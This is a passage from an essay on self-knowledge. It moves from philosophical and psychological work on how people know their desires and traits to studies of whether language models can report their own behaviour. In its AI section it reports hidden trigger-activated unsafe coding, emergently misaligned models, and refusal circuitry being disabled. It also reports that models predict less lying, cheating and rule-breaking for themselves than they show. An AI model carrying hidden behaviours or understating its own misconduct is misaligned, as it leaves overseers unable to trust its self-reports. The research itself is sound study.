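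She might well resist it. Going back over her daydreams, she may notice that the baby in them is always like the son she already has. Perhaps she wants to have her first child all over again rather than have a second. If she had noticed only that the daydreams made her happy, she would have wrongly concluded that she wanted a second child.

On Lawlor's account, Katherine looks for the best explanation of why she keeps thinking about babies, rather than asking whether it would be reasonable to want one. One sign that she has found it is that the desire she ascribes to herself explains her daydreams. Another is that the daydreams then change, so that she stops wondering whether to have a child and starts wondering how. Neither sign is conclusive, because some people can't bear not knowing what they want, so they seize on the first answer and feel relieved whether or not it is true.

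The inference also depends on what causes such daydreams. Lawlor speculates that desires cause vivid images because a desire that captures a person's attention is more likely to be satisfied. But a woman might picture newborns all week simply because her sister has just had one, and she needs to know whether this is the cause before she infers a desire from the images.

Lawlor allows that some simple desires, such as wanting a cold drink, may be obvious to the person who has them. In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a draft chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Quassim Cassam suggests that people may know even these desires by an inference too quick to notice. His example is a customer who orders champagne and realises, as soon as he has said it, that he wanted a vodka martini. The example suggests that a feeling can be evidence of a simple desire, but it doesn't show that a customer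 who orders champagne and is pleased with it has inferred anything.

Cassam also answers Boghossian's regress argument. Boghossian argues that a person can infer one of her beliefs from another only if she already knows that she has the other. Katherine's inference starts from passing thoughts and feelings, which aren't beliefs. Cassam can allow that she knows about these without inference, because his inferentialism covers only standing states.

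### Why knowing one's character takes effort

Cassam thinks philosophers have spent too long on trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. He contrasts this with "substantial" self-knowledge, such as knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. According to a review of his *Self-Knowledge for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accuses his rationalist opponents of describing an imaginary, supremely rational species, *homo philosophicus*. Real people often have beliefs and desires that they ought not to have, so they can't learn what they think just by working out what they ought to think.

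In *Knowing Yourself*, another chapter of the draft, Cassam asks how a man called Woody could know that he is fastidious. Woody labels his files, folds his clothes at bedtime and nags his teenage children about their bedrooms, even though they are tidy by teenage standards. His behaviour alone doesn't show that he is fastidious, because he might label files out of fear of his boss. Being fastidious is partly a matter of what one cares about. Woody notices that he is dismayed when he remembers leaving his desk in a mess, and that he wants to tidy it as soon as possible. From this he infers that he cares about tidiness.

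He then needs a second inference to get from caring about tidiness to being fastidious. He has to have the concept of fastidiousness and judge whether he cares *enough* to qualify. He may also wonder whether he has obsessive-compulsive disorder instead. He could go wrong at any of these points, and he may not like the answer. Cassam says that this sort of knowledge takes effort and that other people can reasonably challenge it, which they can hardly do when someone says he believes he is wearing socks.

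### The evidence that other people lack

Katherine's best friend, Melissa, also wants to know whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa can rely only on what Katherine says and does, while Katherine can also draw on her daydreams, inner speech and feelings. Cassam thinks they would know in the same way, but from different evidence. Katherine could describe her daydreams to Melissa, who could then draw the same conclusion.

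Private evidence helps more with some dispositions than with others. A tendency to worry shows largely in what a person feels, so she should be well placed to know about it. If she tends to interrupt, the people she interrupts may notice it more than she does. Private evidence can also mislead. A man who feels sympathy whenever he reads an appeal for flood victims may think he is generous, while his friends, who know only that he never gives anything, have a better idea of what he is like.

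Peter Carruthers applies a view like Ryle's to nearly the whole mind. He proposes in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) that people know their own and others' beliefs, desires and similar attitudes only through a single "mindreading" faculty, which interprets sensory information. When people interpret themselves, this information includes their mental images and silent speech as well as their behaviour and circumstances. Carruthers thinks the faculty evolved for dealing with other people and that humans only later came to use it on themselves.

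Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, doubt that people have any clear advantage in knowing their own minds on this theory. Carruthers seems to suggest that they do, because they have additional sensory information about themselves. But more information improves a person's judgement only if they interpret it well, and the man who reads the flood appeal doesn't.

Carruthers's theory is a bigger threat to Bilgrami than Lawlor's is. Lawlor claims only that inference is one common way of finding out what one wants. If Carruthers is right, people have to interpret themselves even to learn of their commitments, and presumably they could get the interpretation wrong. The University of Maryland's *Cover Blurb* for his book *The Opacity of Mind* says the book concludes, among other things, that there is no such thing as conscious agency, which an agentialist could hardly accept.

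### Treating oneself as a stranger

The usual objection to inferentialism is that it makes people know themselves only as an observer would. Coliva imagines a woman who finds herself pushing a trolley round a supermarket and infers that she must intend to buy groceries. If someone asked what she was doing, she could only offer a hypothesis. Coliva thinks the woman would not seem fully responsible for her shopping, because she would learn of her reasons only after watching herself act.

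This is a good objection to the view that people *always* know their intentions by inference. It has much less force against inferring dispositions, which Coliva herself thinks people often have to do. In one of her examples, a mother compares how she treats her two children and infers that she prefers her daughter. The mother might have miscounted, perhaps by forgetting some of the times she was generous to her son. But her counting isn't peculiar, and it would be worse if she assumed that she had no favourite because a good mother wouldn't have one.

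Cassam replies that people can fully endorse an attitude they have inferred. Katherine may feel that her desire for a child is all the more her own because it keeps turning up in her dreams. He contrasts her with a woman who has never been interested in having children but persuades herself that she ought to have one. If she comes to want a child as a result, the desire may feel alien to her even though she reached it by weighing reasons, as Moran recommends.

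Looking at oneself from outside seems to be the right attitude to take toward one's traits. A manager who wonders whether he is a bully should ask himself why the office goes quiet when he comes in, and perhaps ask his staff. He won't find out by considering whether bullying is wrong. Once he knows the answer, he also has to decide what to do about it, as the gambler does.

Whether people are any good at this sort of inference is a question for psychologists.

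### Misreported reasons for a choice

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the best-known evidence that people can be wrong about what influences their choices. In one study it describes, the researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

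In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had made the choices. They concluded that people explain their own behaviour by applying common ideas about why anyone does such things. This supports Ryle's claim about method, but it also suggests that making a choice oneself gives little advantage in explaining it.

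The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), point out that shoppers may have compared the pairs one after another, keeping the latest unless it seemed worse. A shopper who did this was right to say that she chose her pair for the quality she perceived in it. Position affected her choice only by determining which pair she looked at last.

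A later experiment is harder to explain this way. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the choice, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been why they chose the other one.

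But people may do better with help. Petitmengin and colleagues, in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), repeated the trick after an interviewer had helped people describe how they made their choice. These people noticed the swap about four times in five, compared with one in three without the interview. It seems that some people who give a false explanation could have given a better one if they had paid attention to the right things.

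Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original argument doesn't apply to responses that the conscious self causes, such as Carol's decision to take the bus because there was no ferry.

Cassam appeals to a different experiment as evidence *for* inferentialism. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) gave 60 students some long and tedious tasks. They then paid some students a dollar, and others twenty dollars, to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who were paid a dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than did those who were paid twenty dollars or those who hadn't been asked to say anything. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that the students paid a dollar inferred from their own behaviour that they must have enjoyed the tasks, since nobody would lie for a dollar.

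If Bem is right, these students probably inferred something false, because the students who told no lie found the same tasks dull. Festinger himself thought that lying for so little made the students uncomfortable, and that they came to like the tasks to feel better about it. In that case they may have reported their new attitude correctly, but they needn't have inferred it. So on either explanation, the students aren't an example of people *knowing* an attitude by inferring it from behaviour, though Bem's would show that people form beliefs about themselves this way.

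### Predicting one's own generosity

*Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, compares what students at Cornell University said they would do with what they did. Some weeks before a charity's annual flower sale, Epley and Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil. Of these students, 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. In the end, 43% bought one.

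In another of their experiments, students imagined receiving five dollars for taking part and having the chance to give some of it to charity. They expected to give $2.44 on average, and thought others would give $1.83. Students who really had the choice gave $1.53.

In both cases the students were wrong about themselves and much closer to the truth about everyone else. It seems they would have made better predictions by treating themselves as strangers. They probably allowed for forgetfulness and lack of cash when predicting what other students would do, but seem to have relied on their good intentions when predicting their own behavior. Koehler and Poon's *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions* (2006) supports this explanation. They found that people give too much weight to how strongly they intend to do something, and too little to whether circumstances will make it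 easy.

But a student who ignored what she knew about herself would be less accurate in one respect. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were too flattering on average, but were better than their predictions about others at distinguishing those who would behave well from those who wouldn't. Someone who says she will buy a daffodil is more likely to buy one than someone who says she won't, although both are less likely to buy one than they think. The best method may be to start from what most people do and then adjust for what one knows about oneself.

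People have even less to go on when a situation is unlike any they have been in. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to a victim they couldn't see. *Knowing Yourself* reports that everyone went up to at least 300 volts, and 65% went all the way to 450. When Milgram described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part, all of them expected they would refuse at some point.

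The philosopher Gilbert Harman concludes from such findings that there is no reason to believe in character traits as people ordinarily think of them, because the situation explains what people do. If he is right, Woody is wrong to think he is fastidious, since nobody is. Cassam replies that traits can explain some behaviour without explaining all of it. Woody tidies at home, at work and at bedtime, and it would be hard to find a separate cause in each situation. Cassam's reply seems right, but it also suggests that evidence of a trait is a poor guide to behaviour in very different situations.

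People can also mispredict their feelings. Coliva cites research on "affective forecasting" which found that people expect a lottery win to make them happy for good, though winners soon return to their usual level of happiness. This example is now less secure, because Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that large prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, although the effects on day-to-day happiness were smaller.

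### Which traits people judge best in themselves

Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) tested whether people judge their own personalities better than their acquaintances do. The 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. Vazire then compared the ratings with how the participants did on a series of behavioural tests.

Vazire expected people to judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, but worse on traits they care about having, such as intelligence. Her results roughly matched this. Participants were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, and their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. Everyone, including the strangers, did about equally well on traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness.

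These results fit an inferentialist account well. An anxious woman has evidence that her friends lack, because she feels anxious even when she looks calm. She has no such advantage in judging her own cleverness, and she has a reason to overrate it. But the study can't show that she infers that she is anxious, since someone who simply felt it would judge it just as accurately.

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (2010), a meta-analysis by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones covering more than 40,000 people, found that other people's ratings of a person's character predicted her academic achievement and job performance better than her own ratings did. A later meta-analysis by Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (2019), found little sign that people rate their own personalities more favourably, on average, than people who know them well rate them. So vanity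 may not be the main reason people misjudge their traits. They may be too hard on themselves as often as too generous, or may not know how they compare with others.

### Predicting one's score on a test of bias

Biases should be even harder to know about, because many psychologists have described them as unconscious. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. If someone sorts faster when "good" shares a key with white faces than when it shares one with black faces, the result is supposed to show an implicit preference for white people.

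In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on tests of their implicit attitudes toward five social groups. Across four studies, the predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the scores were only weakly related to the attitudes participants professed. The accuracy didn't depend on how much the researchers had explained about the test. Participants also did better than they would have by guessing how people in general respond.

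This measures a limited kind of accuracy. A man can correctly predict that he will show more bias against one group than against another without knowing whether he is more biased than his neighbours. He may also have inferred his results from things that anyone could know about him. Morris and Kurdi tested this in eight further studies with about 8,000 people, reported in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes: Large-Scale Investigations of Mechanism and Scope* (2023). People predicted their own scores for a wide range of targets far better than observers who knew only such things as their age and sex. But accuracy varied widely between people, and they seemed to base their predictions more on their professed attitudes than on the implicit ones they were trying to predict.

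People seem able to find out more about their biases than psychologists used to think, at least when asked the right question. That matters for whether someone like Colin, who marked down applications with foreign names, could have been expected to discover his bias. But Kurdi and colleagues' *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), a meta-analysis of 217 research reports, found that scores on the test were only weakly related to how people behave towards members of other groups, so Colin might predict his score correctly and still not know how he treats applicants.

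### Broken predictions and commitments

Coliva, who draws on a discussion by Brie Gertler, accepts that people are often wrong about their traits, their future feelings and the causes of their actions. She argues that these errors don't undermine their authority about their commitments. For example, a man can know that he intends to be loyal without knowing whether he will be.

The daffodil sale shows why it is hard to use such studies against the authority thesis. Suppose a student said that she would buy a flower and then walked past the stall. If she was predicting her behaviour, she was wrong about a disposition, and the thesis doesn't cover dispositions. If she was saying what she was committed to, she may have been right, because people can still have commitments they fail to live up to. Epley and Dunning only counted the flowers students bought. To find out which she meant, they would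 have had to remind her of what she had said and see whether she thought she ought to have bought one.

If most of the students had shrugged, as Victor did over the housework, Bilgrami would have had a great many Victors to explain.

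## What language models can report about their own behaviour

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes how the model tends to respond.

A model that usually abandons a correct answer when the user objects has a disposition in the same sense that a fragile glass does. Such dispositions are easier to study than people's. Epley and Dunning could watch each student at the daffodil sale only once, but a researcher can put a model in the same situation a thousand times. She can also give it a new tendency by fine-tuning, or alter its internal activity while it answers. None of this depends on whether a model has commitments or is accountable for anything.

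### Four explanations of an accurate report

Suppose a model reports that it often gives in when users push back, and tests show that it does. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The model's training included a description of the tendency. Models that correctly name the company that made them probably learned the name in this way.
- The model inferred the tendency from the conversation. Perhaps it had already given in twice, as anyone reading along could see.
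- The model drew on general knowledge of similar models. Many chatbots give in under pressure, and this one is a chatbot.
- The tendency itself, or whatever in the network produces it, caused the report.

We can't determine which explanation is right from accuracy alone. A model that had learned to report that it has every known chatbot fault would often be correct, even if it had no knowledge of its own dispositions.

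Researchers therefore compare the model with an outside predictor, usually another model with the same information. A self-report shows special access only if the model predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider. By this test, Katherine has no special access to her desire for a child if Melissa does just as well after hearing about the daydreams.

An outsider that reads the same conversation and has the same information about chatbots can make the same inferences. If the model still describes its own behaviour more accurately, these inferences probably don't explain its success. To rule out that the model is repeating a description it learned in training, researchers have to keep such descriptions out of the training data, or change the model's behaviour after training and see whether its reports change too.

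### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison between models' predictions of their own behaviour and those of an outside predictor. They asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". They also asked models whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

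Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour little better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On tasks that neither had seen in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. When they swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

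Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models had just memorised facts about themselves. They took the GPT-4o that could predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed how it answered other prompts but included no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model repeating memorised facts should have kept predicting the old answers.

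Binder and colleagues suggest that the network computes its response to the imaginary prompt and then reports the second character. Nora did something similar on the bus, but she left things out of the case she imagined. The model, by contrast, has the exact prompt, and it processes the imagined case with the same network that would process the real one.

This would also explain why the models failed when their answers were long, since a network can't work out a whole story in the instant before it replies. The models could not reliably predict the length of a response, the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable.

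The models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour also disappeared for the disposition most like a character trait. When Binder and colleagues asked whether Llama would change its answer after a user said "Are you sure?", Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. The two models were trained differently, so Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does just because it is more like itself than GPT-4o is. A better test is whether a model's reports match its own behaviour more closely than they match the behaviour of a very similar model.

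One study tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. It measured the probability that each model gave to each sentence in pairs like "The dogs are barking" and "The dogs is barking", which directly measures the model's tendency to produce that sentence. It then asked the model which sentence was better.

The models mostly answered questions about grammar correctly, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, and no better than the similarity between the models would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. It seems that models answer questions about grammar using information about English that very similar models share, rather than information about their own tendencies.

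This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, because their models needed training before they could predict themselves, and Song and colleagues tested models without it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the more optimistic claim that models have privileged access to their own arbitrary preferences. It uses idiosyncratic tasks, in which the answer depends on those preferences and not on logic.

### Clues in the conversation

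A model can seem to observe its own workings when it is only inferring them from the text. Chatbots have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then estimated its own temperature. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well, as Ryle would have expected.

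Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of people's actions into two groups according to a model's internal activity while it read them. After seeing some examples, the model could tell which group a new description belonged to. This looks like knowledge of its internal activity, since the researchers had used that activity to make the groups.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a simple classifier on the words alone, as represented before the network processes them, and it did at least as well as the model. They also made a version of the task in which the groups still depended on the model's internal activity but were unrelated to the descriptions' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always naming the larger group. The model had probably been classifying the descriptions by their meaning, which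 happened to match the researchers' groups.

### Tendencies that came from fine-tuning

Another way to rule out descriptions learned in training is to give a model a tendency without ever describing it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as risk-seeking choices, and then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the models could describe these tendencies. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that had learned to write unsafe code and said, "The code I write is insecure."

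General knowledge about chatbots wouldn't lead a model to report that it writes unsafe code, since most chatbots don't do this on purpose. In a fresh conversation, the model also has no examples to infer the tendency from. So fine-tuning must have affected the report. But this doesn't show that the model has special access to its own dispositions, because anyone who had read the training examples could have given the same description.

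When a model fine-tuned to choose risky options describes itself as a risk-taker, the tendency may not have caused the report. Fine-tuning may have changed something in the network that causes both. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes work by Bozoukov and colleagues that is compatible with this explanation. They found that a single adjustment to a network's internal activity, specific to the tendency, could account for such self-descriptions. If the behaviour and the report have a common cause, the report is still useful evidence of the behaviour, just as a rash is evidence of a fever when measles causes both.

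In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to have randomly chosen tendencies, so general knowledge was even less help in guessing them. Suppose a model learns from examples to choose flats by giving a lot of weight to ceiling height, a little to rent and none to the view. It can't work this out from what people or chatbots usually care about. Plunkett found that the models could accurately report how much weight they gave each feature. Further training made the reports more accurate, including reports about some decisions that the models had not learned through fine-tuning. However, as Singh and colleagues note, a model may have stored during training a fact about how it weighs features, without monitoring its decisions as it makes them.

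Models' self-reports can also change when further training reverses a tendency. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become generally harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. These models described themselves as more harmful, even without examples in the conversation. After the researchers trained them to behave well again, they described themselves as less harmful. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code.

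Developers would most like models to report tendencies that tests are likely to miss, such as writing unsafe code only when a certain rare phrase appears in the prompt. One proposed solution is an "introspection adapter", an add-on meant to make a new model describe its own hidden behaviours. It is trained with many models whose hidden behaviours are already known. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried the adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of one model, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. Its success rate ranged from 100% on some versions to zero on others, so a model that reports nothing unusual may still have a hidden tendency.

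### Noticing an inserted concept

The most direct way to test for a causal link is to change something inside the network and see whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) reports such a test on several versions of Claude, a model made by Lindsey's employer, Anthropic. Lindsey recorded the network's activity in response to a prompt about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represents the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

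Claude Opus 4.1, the best model Lindsey tested, both detected an insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. Lindsey also checked that the inserted patterns didn't just make the model answer yes to every question.

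A trained-in description can't explain these successes, since the researcher chose the concept. General knowledge of chatbots can't explain them either, and neither can anything in the conversation. But the model failed most of the time, sometimes in odd ways. When the researcher inserted the concept of the ocean, the model reported noticing nothing and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

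In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply. When he asked about it, the model said the word had been an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its internal activity before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier activity when it reports what it meant. In this respect it did better than many of Johansson and Hall's participants, who defended choosing a face they had rejected, although Lindsey could make its reports wrong by altering that activity.

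*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the basic result in openly available models and looked for its source. Models trained only to predict text did not have the ability. One such model reported a concept about 40% of the time, whether or not one was present. The ability appeared after training that taught models to prefer some responses to others. Detecting a concept and identifying it depended on largely different parts of the network.

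Some of what models learn in training seems to make their reports less accurate. Chatbots often learn to deny having thoughts, and the researchers suspected that this suppressed accurate reports. When they disabled the part of one model's activity that makes it refuse requests, it noticed inserted concepts 63.8% of the time, up from 10.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose from zero to 7.3%.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are specifically detecting changes to their internal activity. They added trials in which they inserted nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed to pass Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as insertions. The models still couldn't tell these trials from real insertions when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. Perhaps the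 models detect only that something is unusual, and not whether the cause is in their internal activity or the prompt.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. But even if their explanation is right for Claude too, the inserted pattern still caused the report. They question instead whether the network represents its state as its own, and Lindsey also says he has not shown this directly.

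A causal link between an internal signal and a model's reports is also not enough for privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their reports depend on a chosen internal signal. It notes that testing for privileged access would still require training a different model to predict the first model's answers and checking whether it did as well as the first model.

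These experiments also concern passing states. An inserted concept is more like the words "have another" going through Katherine's head than like her desire for a child, because it is present in the network while the model answers. A tendency to give in under pressure may not be present in this way when nobody is applying pressure.

### Asking current models what they would do

The natural way to ask about such a tendency is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how much one can learn this way. They used six small and medium-sized models and three more powerful ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the latter three with and without extended reasoning. Their nine tests covered behaviours including discrimination, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks, and breaking rules while acting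 as an agent that carries out a task over many steps.

Each test included many situations. In the test of giving in to users, for example, the situations were exam subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each one. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated the predictions with the model's behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, while 0 would mean that the predictions were no help in identifying which situations were worse.

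| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
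| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models' answers showed some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but almost none specific to themselves. Given the exact questions, the models answered no more accurately when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

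The models may have done poorly because they differed little from one another. If they all behaved alike, a model with perfect self-knowledge could predict its own behaviour no better than one that knew only about AI in general. The models did behave nearly alike in a test of which exam subjects they found hard, but in some of the tests of agents, up to about 97% of the variation that Blandfort and Pawar could reliably measure was specific to the model. The agent results also need some care, since the models saw only how each task began and would have had to forecast a long series of steps.

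The more powerful models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Extended reasoning improved some predictions, but it improved predictions about AI agents in general just as much.

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was that they predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour. The gap was about 15 percentage points when they had only a description to go on. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject. The students at Cornell also expected better of themselves than of others, but their predictions at least helped to show which of them would behave well.

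Blandfort and Pawar can't completely rule out that the models knew how they behave and misreported it. They tried various ways of making it easier for a model to admit to bad behaviour, but these generally didn't help.

Studies of personality questionnaires have also found mismatches between models' self-reports and their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models said about themselves with how human raters judged their behaviour. The raters saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the raters' judgements. Models that described themselves as wordy did not clearly write more words. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement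 about itself, the less it tended to behave that way.

The errors aren't always flattering. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), models' questionnaire answers differed from their behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported doing more than they did. In the same study, a model's behaviour depended on whether it was making its own decisions, giving advice or carrying out a task. A question such as "Are you impulsive?" may therefore have no definite answer for a model, as "Am I irritable?" may have none for a person.

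Consistent answers don't guarantee that a model will act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and worked out each model's ranking of the outcomes. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices of the same kind, yet the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how the models would play games for money. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

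Other studies mentioned by Blandfort and Pawar have found that stated preferences predict behaviour in certain settings. But these studies did not compare those predictions with ones made without asking the model. If a model correctly predicts that it would refuse to help with a burglary, this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since nearly every chatbot would make the same prediction and refuse.

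### Teaching a model about itself

Fine-tuning helped Binder and colleagues' models to predict single answers. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether it could also teach models about tendencies, such as how often they give in to users, by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had been trained on, but did not improve broadly on other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

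Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why single answers are easier to report. When a model processes a prompt, it computes its answer, so training can connect that answer to a report. But a model that gives in 30% of the time across hundreds of conversations never computes this figure in any one of them. Training can only store the figure in the model as a fact, which goes out of date as soon as the tendency changes.

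A model could instead look up its record whenever somebody asked, as the gambler does when he counts his broken resolutions. This might make its statements about itself more accurate, but it wouldn't give the model an advantage over an outsider with the same record, and in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment the outsider used the record better.

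## Whether the two theses apply to animals, organisations and AI systems

Bilgrami's theses are about accountable agents and their commitments, so they apply to a language model, a dog or a bank only if it is accountable or has commitments. Measuring how well a model predicts its own behaviour doesn't settle this, because researchers can do it without asking whether anyone could justly resent the model or whether it thinks it ought to do anything.

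### What each account requires

The transparency thesis applies only to agents who can be justified targets of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. A system that can't be a justified target of these attitudes is not a counterexample, however little it knows about itself. The authority thesis applies only to systems that have commitments, and having commitments requires being ready to accept criticism for falling short and to try to do better. Both theses also concern second-order beliefs, which seem to require some concept of belief or desire. A dog, for example, may want a walk without having any beliefs about its wants.

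McGeer requires a system to regulate itself by making claims about itself and then keeping its words and actions consistent. She thinks we owe people deference about their own minds because we treat them as responsible agents, so accurate self-reports alone would not entitle a system to this deference.

Empiricist accounts require much less of a system. On an inner sense account, for example, it needs only a mechanism that takes the system's states as input and reliably produces representations of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Armstrong, who calls this process "a mere flow of information or beliefs". Such a mechanism needn't involve language or any sense of right and wrong.

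| Requirement | Most animals | Organisations | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified target of reactive attitudes (transparency thesis) | Mostly not | Often, though some philosophers disagree | Doubtful |
| Readiness to accept criticism and do better (authority thesis) | Probably not | Some of them | Disputed |
| Self-regulation in the light of one's own claims (McGeer) | No | Yes, when they keep to their policies | Partly, within a conversation |
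| Reliable method or mechanism (empiricist accounts) | Perhaps, for some states | Yes, through records and audits | For a few states, and unreliably |

A system can meet the last requirement without meeting the others. According to the transparency thesis, accountable agents know certain of their states. It doesn't follow that a system nobody can blame lacks self-knowledge, or that a system with accurate self-knowledge is to blame for anything. For example, a printer can correctly indicate that it is low on ink, but it would make no sense to resent it for running out.

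### Animals

Baldwin says that animals use perceptual information to pursue their goals, but that by and large their behaviour lacks the kind of structure that makes reactive attitudes appropriate. This leaves room for exceptions, and people do have such attitudes towards their pets. A shepherd might be grateful to the dog that found him in the snow. If his gratitude is justified, the transparency thesis implies that the dog knew of the desire it acted on. Anyone who doubts that dogs have beliefs about their desires must therefore say that the gratitude is unjustified or that the thesis is false.

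A dog that cowers when its owner shouts at it about a chewed shoe may also seem to accept criticism. But if it would cower just as much when the cat had chewed the shoe, it is reacting to the shouting, not accepting that it did wrong.

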